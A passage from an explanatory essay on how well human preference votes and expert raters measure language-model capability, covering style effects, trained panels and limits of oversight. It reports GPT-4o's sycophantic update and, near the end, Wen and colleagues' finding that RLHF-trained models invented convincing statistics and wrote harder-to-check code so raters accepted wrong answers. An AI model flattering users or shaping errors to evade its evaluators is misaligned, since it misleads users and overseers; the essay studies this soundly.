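| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Correcting the ranking for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven benchmarks. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so the data do not show that the correction does harm, but they also do not support the idea that it brings the ranking closer to capability.

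The overall figures may hide improvements in how particular models are ranked. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Most people who follow these models would find the corrected order more believable. But neither model was among the 38 matched with the Epoch index, so the comparison with that index couldn't check the largest changes.

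Zilinskas and colleagues also found that models that use more formatting tend to have higher uncorrected ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Voters may be rewarding the formatting, or better models may format more. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 30 percent higher odds of winning in votes cast after a single exchange, and 7 percent higher odds after a longer conversation. The smaller effect could mean that people are less impressed by bold type once they have read more carefully, or that the users who chose to continue were different from the start. As the researchers say, settling the matter requires an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

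### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. The downloadable model was different. According to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it came about 32nd when Arena tested it, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

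According to the statement Willison reposted, when the site's operators disclosed that Meta had customised the experimental version for human preference, they also published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and changed their rules. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta told reporters that it experimented with many variants.

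Anyone who took the score to describe the downloadable model was wrong, because voters had judged a different model. It is harder to establish whether style also swayed them. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain little of its advantage over the released version. The rest could come from tone and other features that style control did not count, or from more helpful answers. The two versions probably had similar knowledge, which makes tone the likelier explanation, but the rankings can't confirm it.

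The episode does show that tuning a model for voters can raise its rank by about 30 places. Picking the highest-scoring of many equally good variants could not raise it nearly that much by luck.

### Programmers and their assistants

Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, but they might judge better after trying to use it. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had 243 programmers, mostly students, solve coding tasks for 35 minutes. Some had no AI help, and the others each had one model, either as a chat assistant or as autocomplete. Hidden tests checked whether the submitted code worked.

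Programmers took an average of 400 seconds per task without a model's help. The table shows how the models changed that time and how often programmers accepted the models' autocomplete suggestions. Meta's CodeLlama 34b is larger than CodeLlama 7b and does better on benchmarks.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% |
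| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% |

Programmers accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful, but they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. Among those who used chat, the difference was 23 percent. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance.

There is little evidence for such a general claim. Most of the conflict comes from one pair of models, and the difference between their acceptance rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 did best on both measures in the table. The "preferences" were also acceptance rates rather than votes between models. Each participant used only one model, and programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it in place and then delete it. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b were more likely than those from CodeLlama-7b to still be in the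 code up to a minute later, which agrees with the productivity results. Whether programmers keep a suggestion may therefore be a better sign of its quality than whether they first accept it.

Participants' complaints suggest why they disliked the larger model. In autocomplete, more than half of the comments on it mentioned suggestions that ignored the context. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Speed is separate from both style and capability, so it would need its own term in the equation. Slow replies are a good reason to prefer another product, but here they outweighed the greater capability that was helping the people who complained.

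Benchmark scores did not precisely predict productivity either. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85 percent higher than CodeLlama-34b's on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but its users were only 8 percent faster, and the confidence interval included zero. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's, although they rated GPT-4o more helpful.

### How closely votes follow benchmarks

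Despite these failures, the preferred model tends to be the more capable one. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues had more than 2,000 people compare four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 in about 13,000 conversations. Scores on most of 160 benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores on school exams and 0.79 with scores on defining words. The French votes and the RSI Arena ratings had correlations of 0.72 to 0.75 with broad measures of capability.

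A correlation of 0.73 is as high as one could reasonably expect, because the median rank correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks is also 0.73, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*. By this standard, a ranking from votes agrees with a benchmark about as well as another benchmark would.

The Llama 2 result is weaker evidence than its 160 benchmarks suggest, because it covers only four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24, and any two scores that rise with model size will correlate, so the benchmarks are far from being 160 separate confirmations. But the four models had the same maker and similar training, so their styles were probably alike. The equation predicts that votes will follow capability when styles differ little, and they did, except for ratings on safety and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, which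 mostly fell as benchmark scores rose.

With a correlation of 0.73, and if both scores follow bell curves, the preferred model in a randomly chosen pair also has the higher benchmark score about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But random pairs include many easy cases, such as a small old model against a large new one. If the choice is limited to models whose capabilities are spread only a third as widely, and everything else that affects votes varies as much as before, the correlation falls to about 0.35 and the preferred model is the more capable one in about 61 percent of pairs. The figure would be lower still for neighbours on a leaderboard.

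*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of this kind. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), total scores on five benchmarks had rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.37 with preferences for helpfulness or honesty. Among models with at least 70 billion, the range was only 0.04 to 0.20. However, the preferences came from reward models rather than people. Reward models are programs trained to predict which answers raters will like, and they may give more weight to style than people do.

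In the same study, the benchmarks contained more information about preferences than their totals suggested. When the researchers weighted each question to predict preferences among smaller models, the correlations for the largest models rose to between 0.33 and 0.71. Some questions evidently test things that matter to people's preferences, but they have little effect on an ordinary total because there are thousands of others. So even if style isn't fooling the judges, a correlation may be low because the benchmark measures different capabilities from the ones they value.

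### Damage that raters noticed

People can also notice a loss that barely shows up in automatic tests. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) studied Cohere models after quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. When they cut the largest model from 16 bits per number to 4, its scores on automatic tests fell by an average of 1.7 percent in Japanese and 0.3 percent in French. Native-level speakers also compared the two versions' answers to 150 difficult prompts. By their judgments, the drop was 16.0 percent in Japanese and 16.6 percent in French.

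The percentages from human judgments and automatic tests are not comparable. The human figure is how far the compressed model's win rate fell below 50 percent, as a share of 50, so 16 percent means that the compressed model won 42 percent of comparisons and the original won 58 percent. That is still a stronger preference for the original than would be expected from the automatic tests. On multiple-choice questions in nine languages, compression lowered average accuracy from 66.7 to 65.7 percent. With a one-point gap like that, a perfect judge of correctness would prefer the original in 50.5 percent of comparisons. The gap would have to be 16 points for that judge to prefer it in 58 percent.

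With only 150 prompts, two identical models would split at least as unevenly as 58 to 42 about 6 percent of the time, and these were the two worst results among the four languages other than English. The average over all four is better evidence. The compressed model won about 45 percent of 600 comparisons, which would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent. On easier prompts the results were mixed, and the Japanese raters slightly preferred the compressed version.

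Difficult prompts may expose damage that easier tests miss. On a smaller model, the same compression lowered mathematics scores by 13.1 percent but barely affected translation. The raters may also have noticed unnatural wording, which the automatic tests mostly did not measure. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) compressed a Llama model by a different method and found no disproportionate damage to languages other than English in automatic tests, but acknowledges that a loss of naturalness is hard to measure without native speakers.

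The preference for the original is a sign that something got worse, which the automatic tests barely detected. The preference can't show whether the compressed model made more mistakes or wrote less natural Japanese. Checking the same 150 answers for errors would distinguish between these explanations.

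## Selecting and training the people who judge

The raters who noticed that compression had damaged a model's Japanese all knew the language at a native level, whereas visitors to Arena need no qualification. When food companies want to know how two products differ, rather than which one people like, they select and train a group of raters called a panel. ISO's 2023 standard on selecting and training tasters describes the panel as a "measuring instrument".

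### How to make a panel

Candidates first take screening tests. The tests ISO lists cover colour vision, loss of taste or smell, texture, hearing, and the ability to describe what one perceives. Those who pass then practise detecting weak stimuli and distinguishing between different strengths, and a trainer tells them whether they were right. They also agree on a vocabulary, so that each word, such as "bitter" or "astringent", means the same thing to everyone. They use reference samples to learn the rating scales. For example, a sugar solution of known strength might define 5 out of 10 for sweetness.

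The checks continue after training. ISO's 2021 standard for panels that rate the strength of attributes has three main measures of performance. Discrimination means an assessor's scores differ when the products do. Repeatability means an assessor gives the same product similar scores on different occasions. Agreement means different assessors find the same differences between the products. Panel leaders can also watch for drift, a gradual change in how the panel scores an unchanged reference product.

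Each step has a counterpart in judging model answers. The most useful tool would be the seeded pair, in which the organisers take two copies of an answer and plant an error in one.

| Step | Food panel | Panel for model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Tell weak sugar water from plain water | Find a planted error in an otherwise correct answer |
| Practice with feedback | Rank solutions by strength, then learn the right order | Judge seeded pairs, then see where the error was |
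| Shared vocabulary | Separate "bitter" from "astringent" | Separate "false" from "unsupported" and "incomplete" |
| Reference samples | A solution that defines 5 out of 10 for sweetness | A sample answer that defines 5 out of 10 for clarity |
| Discrimination check | Samples with a known difference | New seeded pairs, mixed in with ordinary ones |
| Repeatability check | The same sample under a new code | The same pair weeks later, with left and right swapped |
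| Agreement check | Everyone scores the same products | Everyone judges the same pairs |

The repeatability check is harder with text because raters may remember a pair and repeat their earlier choice. If the team can't wait several weeks before showing the pair again, a different pair with an equally serious error is a better test.

Repeatability and agreement are not enough, because raters who always pick the longer answer will repeat their own choices and agree with each other perfectly. Pairs seeded with a known error expose these raters if the error is often in the longer answer.

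A short screening test will reject many good raters. Suppose candidates judge 20 seeded pairs and need 15 correct to pass. Only 2 percent of people who guess will pass, but 38 percent of people whose true success rate is 75 percent will fail. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 26, 4 percent of guessers pass and only 5 percent of the good raters fail. A team that screens hundreds of candidates will still admit some lucky guessers, so it should retest everyone who passes.

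ISO also separates two meanings of "expert". In the general sense, an expert has the knowledge or experience to give an opinion in some field. An expert sensory assessor has shown sensitivity in tests, has considerable training, and makes consistent and repeatable assessments. A wine merchant may be an expert only in the first sense, and so may a doctor who rates medical answers from a language model. To find out how consistently the doctor grades, someone has to show the doctor a few pairs of answers a second time.

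### Why the panel doesn't vote on what it likes

Food scientists use analytical panels to find out how bitter a beer is, and consumers to find out whether people like it. They often measure liking on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". According to ANSI's *ISO 8586:2023*, the Quartermaster Food and Container Institute developed this scale in the early 1950s.

Trained tasting panels and consumers are kept apart because selection and training make panel members unlike customers. Someone who has spent weeks learning to detect the cardboard note in stale beer may dislike a beer that most drinkers enjoy. Untrained consumers know what they like, but they tend not to rate separate qualities independently. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which ratings of different qualities of machine-generated text, such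 as grammar and coherence, were often correlated and may have been conflated.

For language models, using both a trained panel and ordinary users could help separate style from capability, which votes alone cannot do. The panel could count the false statements in each answer and rate its clarity, while the users voted on the same answers without seeing the panel's scores. The developer could then estimate how many votes an answer loses for each false statement, and how much of that loss clear writing makes up for. If the same people did both jobs, how much they liked an answer might affect how hard they looked for errors in it.

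### Do discerning users see what crowds miss?

Admirers of GPT-4.5 who were disappointed by Karpathy's poll thought the crowd had missed what more discerning users could see. A better example for their side came two months later, when OpenAI was preparing to release an update to GPT-4o. The update did well in automatic tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway, finished the rollout on April 25, and began to withdraw it on April 28 because it was too eager to please users, even validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI now says the release was "the wrong call" and has promised to give more weight to such testers' judgments.

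The testers were right that something was wrong, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The testers and the users were also answering different questions. The users showed whether they liked the model, while the testers judged whether it behaved as it should. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers who have internalised its written rules for model behaviour, which makes them more like a trained panel than like users with unusually good taste.

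It is also a single case, which became known because the release went badly. Judging how useful the testers are requires knowing how often they feel that a good model is slightly off. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers raise doubts about 60 percent of bad updates and 30 percent of good ones. Then only 18 percent of the updates they doubt are bad. If they raised doubts about only 5 percent of good updates, the figure would be 57 percent. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate. According to a commentary on the episode in Interconnects, strange models are common during development, it can be very hard to work out what is off about them, and relying on qualitative judgment "feels risky".

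### Spotting machine-written text

Researchers have measured how often people correctly identify machine-written text and how often they mistake human writing for it. Telling two models apart is a different task, but the skills are related, and the results show how much experience can matter.

In 2021, Clark and colleagues had 780 online workers read five passages each and decide whether a person or a machine had written them. The passages were stories, news articles and recipes, cut off soon after 100 words. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Workers were right 57.9 percent of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9 percent when it was GPT-3. They were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2.

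The researchers then gave new groups one of three kinds of brief training. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52 percent. Comparing a human and a machine text from the same prompt raised it to 53 percent, and three practice passages with feedback raised it to 55 percent. Only the last improvement was statistically significant, and only when all types of text were combined. The practice passages changed what people looked at more than they changed accuracy. Reasons based on content rose from 25 to 50 percent of those given, while reasons based on form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47 to 33 percent.

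Four years and several generations of models later, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found people who were far better at recognizing text written by a model. Nine paid freelancers judged whole articles, half from American publications and half written by a model from the same headlines. Four of them did not use language models for writing and did hardly better than chance. The successful judges were the other five, who used the models for writing all the time. None had any training or feedback from the researchers.

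For judgments of one text at a time, d' is z(*H*) − z(*F*), where *H* is the share of machine texts that people call machine-written, *F* is the share of human texts they call machine-written, and z is the inverse of Φ. Unlike accuracy, d' doesn't depend on how readily people say "machine". The figures below are approximate because they pool people of different ability.

| Raters | Hits | False alarms | d' |
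|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, GPT-3, no training | 36% | 35% | 0.0 |
| Clark and colleagues, GPT-3, practice with feedback | 50% | 39% | 0.3 |
| Russell and colleagues, GPT-4o, not using models to write | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues, GPT-4o, frequent users | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

The two studies used different texts. A whole article contains more clues than a 100-word passage, and GPT-4o's writing is easier to recognise than GPT-3's. But the frequent users and the other freelancers read the same articles, so the text can't explain the gap between them. Luck can't explain it either, because the researchers recruited four of the five frequent users after seeing that one like them had done well, and all five then judged 240 new articles. These included text from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, paraphrased text, and text o1-Pro wrote under instructions to avoid the clues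 the five had described. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

Individually, the five were less accurate, averaging about 91 percent. If five people are each right 91 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote should be wrong on about two articles in 300, so a near-perfect vote is unsurprising. It helped that they relied on different clues. One noticed stock names for fictional people, another grammar, another whether the quotations sounded natural. Training them all to use the same clues might improve each of them but make them more likely to be wrong together, which is a drawback of the shared vocabulary that sensory panels aim for. A team that plans to use a majority vote should check whether its raters make the same mistakes, not only whether they agree.

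### Is it skill at judging quality?

The frequent users' most common clue was vocabulary, which came up in 53 percent of their explanations. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came up in 36 percent. Some of their other clues concern quality, including originality (24 percent) and clarity (20 percent). But a person can be excellent at this task without checking whether an article is true. Factual accuracy did not seem to be an important clue for these raters, so Russell and colleagues did not investigate it.

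Raters who rely on telltale style can also fail when the style changes. One of the five took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This rater caught at least 87 percent of the articles from GPT-4o and Claude, but only five of 30 from o1-Pro, which wrote more informally, and none of the 30 o1-Pro articles written to avoid detection. Another rater, who knew the words ChatGPT often uses but had never used Claude, labelled 30 percent of the human articles as machine-written in the round with Claude's articles.

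Being able to spot machine-written text doesn't necessarily help a rater tell one model from another. About two thirds of the articles from both GPT-4o and Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah, so those names are strong evidence of machine writing but give almost no help in identifying the model. The second rater's trouble with Claude suggests that models also have distinctive habits, which frequent users might learn to recognise, but the study did not ask them to.

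*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (Strasser, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that tested knowledge of a subject instead of familiarity with models. Researchers trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then showed people Dennett's answer to a question next to four from the model. Guessing would find the real answer 20 percent of the time. Experts on Dennett found it 51 percent of the time, readers of a philosophy blog 48 percent, and ordinary participants did about as well as chance. Some knowledge of philosophy made a large difference, but expertise on Dennett added little. Here too, people were identifying the author, so a reader who picked one of the model's answers might still have picked the better argument.

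Recognising a model can make someone a worse judge of quality, because the comparison is no longer blind. Answers shown to heavy users may therefore need more disguising than those shown to novices, for instance by putting them all in the same format.

### Experts grading work in their own field

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, who had to pass an interview, a training course and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, people from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The average comparison took more than an hour, far longer than a visitor to a voting site is likely to spend.

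To measure how well graders agreed, the researchers scored each judgment as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are their scores for the same piece of work. The average was 70.8 percent. In a related check, other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and in about 23 percent of their ratings they thought that GPT-5's was actually better.

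Some of the 70.8 percent agreement arises because one side usually wins. If graders prefer a model's work with probability *w* and never declare a tie, two graders who chose at random at that rate would agree *w*² + (1 − *w*)² of the time. GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons, which gives a chance agreement of 52 percent. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent, which gives 78 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, and attribute it to their work being easier to distinguish from a professional's. Agreement on close contests is more relevant to comparing leading models, and it is lower than the average.

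The graders could also have guessed which company's model wrote a response. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Appearance still mattered to expert graders. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work they rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 percent of the time. It stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including correct calculations and following instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for errors in content and layout before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Before that, more than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares. A client would mind those too, so it was reasonable for the graders to count them, but this means the ranking measures the overall quality of finished work and not just its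 accuracy.

A win rate also counts all losses equally. When experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They called about 3 percent of it catastrophic, a category for dangerous mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. A trained panel could record the severity of each error.

### When experts have no answer key

Research proposals are harder to judge than sales forecasts because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by a Claude model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined that researcher's discussion.

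| Which preferences they compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Before filtering, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion helped only when they reported strong confidence in their judgments, and the 68 percent figure comes from just 65 comparisons.

For the final benchmark of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77 percent of the time. The estimate is not circular, because they did not use other researchers' agreement to choose the pairs. But it applies to the clearest cases, so it does not measure how often safety researchers agree on proposals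 in general.

The team also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17 percent of cases, one person had misread the proposal. In another 20 percent, the text was confusing, it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the original question, or one person didn't know about earlier research. Training and clearer instructions might prevent many of these disagreements. In 23 percent, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, which only an experiment could settle. In 21 percent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. More training could resolve that only by teaching them all the same priorities.

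Agreement is also not accuracy. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer, that every expert finds it with probability *q*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

With 77 percent agreement, *q* is 87 percent. But if the experts share a mistaken belief, some of their agreement will come from that belief, and *q* will be lower. In *TASTE*, nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so the labels record what experienced researchers prefer. It is still unknown whether the proposals they prefer lead to better research.

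### Two objections to trained panels

A trained panel no longer represents users, which is a good reason not to use one to predict what users will like. But this can be an advantage when testing whether anyone can tell two models apart. If sensitive and well-trained raters can't find a difference in a large enough test, most users probably won't either. If the raters do find one, the developer still has to test ordinary users to learn what share of them can detect it.

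A panel may miss differences that regular users notice, because it sees a few hundred answers over several sessions, whereas a user may talk to one model every day for a year. A panel trained to spot factual errors may also miss a change in warmth that users notice at once. The training should therefore cover the kinds of difference that matter to users, and the panel should include some regular users of the old model.

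The other objection is Mowshowitz's point that an appeal to good taste can be circular. Organisers can avoid this by choosing raters on some basis other than shared taste, which is easy to do for accuracy. A team can select raters using pairs of answers with planted errors, then compare their votes with a crowd's on new pairs where the better answer is known. If the selected raters choose the better answer more often, they are more discerning by a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. The result applies only to errors that the team knew how to plant, and raters who are good at finding wrong dates may be no better than others at finding gaps in an argument.

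There are no correct answers for judging poems or conversational manner. Showing someone the same pair twice can test whether their taste is stable, and comparing the choices of people who have never met can test whether they agree, but people who follow the same fashion would pass both tests. Predictions are a stronger check. Before each release, testers could write down what they think is wrong with the model and how confident they are that it will cause trouble. After twenty releases, including the ones that went well, the company would know which testers are reliable enough to justify delaying a launch when they feel that a model is "slightly off".

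## Differences that exceed what the judge can check

Well-chosen, well-trained raters can still split evenly between two models of very different capability. This can happen because both models answer the easy prompts correctly, and the raters may not be able to tell when one model gets a hard prompt wrong.

### Why differences show most at middling difficulty

In the GPT-4.5 example, a faultless judge gave model A a win rate of 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are the two models' accuracies. Real raters miss errors. Suppose a rater spots the error in a wrong answer with probability *e*, never doubts a right answer, and tosses a coin after spotting errors in both answers or in neither. The formula becomes

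win rate of A = 1/2 + *e*(*a* − *b*)/2

As prompts get harder, the accuracy gap usually grows at first, because the weaker model starts to fail before the stronger one, while *e* falls. The win rate depends on the product of the gap and *e*, so it peaks at intermediate difficulty. The accuracies and error-spotting rates in this table are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The vote counts meet the same standard as in the earlier tables.

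| Prompts (invented figures) | A is right | B is right | Errors spotted | A's win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99% | 98% | 95% | 50.5% | 68,000 |
| Easy | 95% | 85% | 80% | 54% | 960 |
| Middling | 85% | 55% | 60% | 59% | 190 |
| Hard | 65% | 25% | 20% | 54% | 960 |
| Very hard | 45% | 10% | 3% | 50.5% | 56,000 |

The models differ most on the hard prompts, by 40 points, but raters show the clearest preference on those of medium difficulty. On the very hard prompts, A is right more than four times as often as B, yet the votes look the same as on the very easy prompts, where both models are almost always right.

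A team that sees an even split therefore doesn't know whether to look for harder prompts or better raters. It could find out by giving the raters an answer key for some prompts. If the raters then favour one model, they couldn't check the answers without the key. If they still split evenly, the models were probably about equally accurate on those prompts.

In practice, even experts can miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, which included some errors planted by the researchers. They caught 44 percent of these errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct output. When raters also raise false alarms, *e* in the formula becomes the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.34. With raters like these, a model that was right 30 percentage points more often would win only 55 percent of votes.

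Direct comparison might do a little better. The experts rated how far they agreed with each output, and they rated an output with a planted error lower than a correct one 77 percent of the time. If they chose between two outputs on that basis, *e* would be 0.54 and the same model would win 58 percent of the time. When comparing two answers, a rater can act on doubts that would be too weak to act on when judging one answer alone.

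As models improve, they start to correctly answer the prompts that used to separate them, and the remaining differences appear on harder prompts. If visitors to a voting site kept asking the same kinds of questions, the leading models' scores would converge even if their capabilities did not. The small gaps at the top of Arena's leaderboard are consistent with this explanation, but also with the leading models being about equally capable.

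### Two chess engines

Suppose a club chess player wants to know which of two engines is stronger, and both are far stronger than any human. The player takes 200 positions from real games, gets a move from each engine, and picks the one that seems better without knowing which engine suggested it. In many positions the engines choose the same move. In another, one engine doubles its rooks and the other pushes an edge pawn, and one move is better because of something that happens fifteen moves later. The player can recognise a move that immediately loses a piece, but neither engine makes such moves. So the player picks whichever move looks more natural, and the choices split about evenly or favour the engine with the more human style.

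Then the engines play a match of 100 games. Sixty games end in draws, one engine wins 30 and the other wins 10. If the engines were equally strong, one of them would win 30 or more of the 40 decisive games only about 0.2 percent of the time. The player now has a clear answer without understanding the moves any better than before, because reaching it only required recognising checkmate and counting.

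Votes from thousands more club players would not have replaced the match, because they too would be guessing or going by what looks natural.

The match ranks the engines over whole games but doesn't show which of the two moves was better in a particular position. It also requires rules that define a win and games that are easy to repeat. Most of the work people give to language models lacks these. For example, no game can decide between two pension plans, and it may take thirty years to learn which was better.

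### Can people rank models abler than themselves?

The chess player's failure with individual moves suggests a general argument:

1. To rank two models on a task, a rater has to recognise which of their answers are better.
2. To recognise the better answer, the rater has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones.
3. Only someone who could have produced the right answer can tell it from a wrong one.
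4. If both models are abler than the rater, the rater could not have produced the right answers to the questions on which the models differ.

It would follow that people's votes carry no information about which of two such models is more capable.

Premise 3 is false as a general rule, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. A person who can't solve a sudoku can check a completed one. A club chess player who can't find a forced checkmate in three moves can follow it when shown.

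In each of these cases, the right answer comes with something short that confirms it. Nothing short confirms that a move is the best one, which is why the player could not compare the engines' suggestions. Claims that something is absent are also hard to confirm. A rater can't tell from a quick inspection that a program has no bugs, even though a single failed test would reveal one. A rater has to read a long report to find out what a summary of it left out, and that reading is most of the work of writing the summary. Checking is also hard when the quality of an answer becomes clear only years later, or when the model that gave the answer is the rater's only source of evidence for it.

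Premise 4 is also too strong. A model can be more capable overall and still lack facts that the rater knows, so a nurse may catch a mistake about ward routine made by a model with excellent medical exam scores. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They found that the people's own knowledge probably contributed, and they warn that the advantage will shrink as models improve. Premise 1 doesn't apply to the chess match, because the player ranked the engines without judging any of their moves.

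Still, *e* tends to fall as models become more capable relative to the rater, though it need not reach zero. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Oversight became less successful as the stronger system improved, whichever method the researchers used. In principle, more votes can make up for a small *e*, but in the very hard row of the table, correctness adds only half a percentage point to A's win rate. A slight disadvantage in style would outweigh that, however many people voted.

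### When wrong answers become more convincing

Some models' errors are easier to spot than others'. If raters spot a share *e*_A of A's errors and *e*_B of B's, then

win rate of A = 1/2 + [*e*_B(1 − *b*) − *e*_A(1 − *a*)]/2

Here 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* are the shares of questions each model gets wrong. The votes depend only on the errors raters spot, so a model can win more votes by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to spot.

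Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the second effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models by reinforcement learning from human feedback and had people judge the models' output from before and after training. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run the program and write their own tests. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and earned more for correct judgments.

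For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because in a pilot the raters had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
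|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. Lower effort doesn't explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

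The trained reading model invented more convincing statistics and quotations than the untrained model did, and its arguments for wrong answers contained contradictions less often. The trained programming model wrote denser code that was harder to follow, so the raters depended more on their tests.

In the programming task, raters caught about 70 percent of wrong programs before the model's training and about 52 percent afterwards. At those rates, if raters never rejected a correct program, a model that was wrong half the time but made the harder-to-spot errors would win 51 percent of votes against a model that was wrong 40 percent of the time and made the easier ones.

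A later code review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on how the misleading answers arose. It reports that the training program cut the reading passages so short that about 87 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the reviewers repeated the training based on Arena votes, this time with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer went up at the expense of correctness. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also have limited information. The reviewers answered that the paper doesn't mention this.

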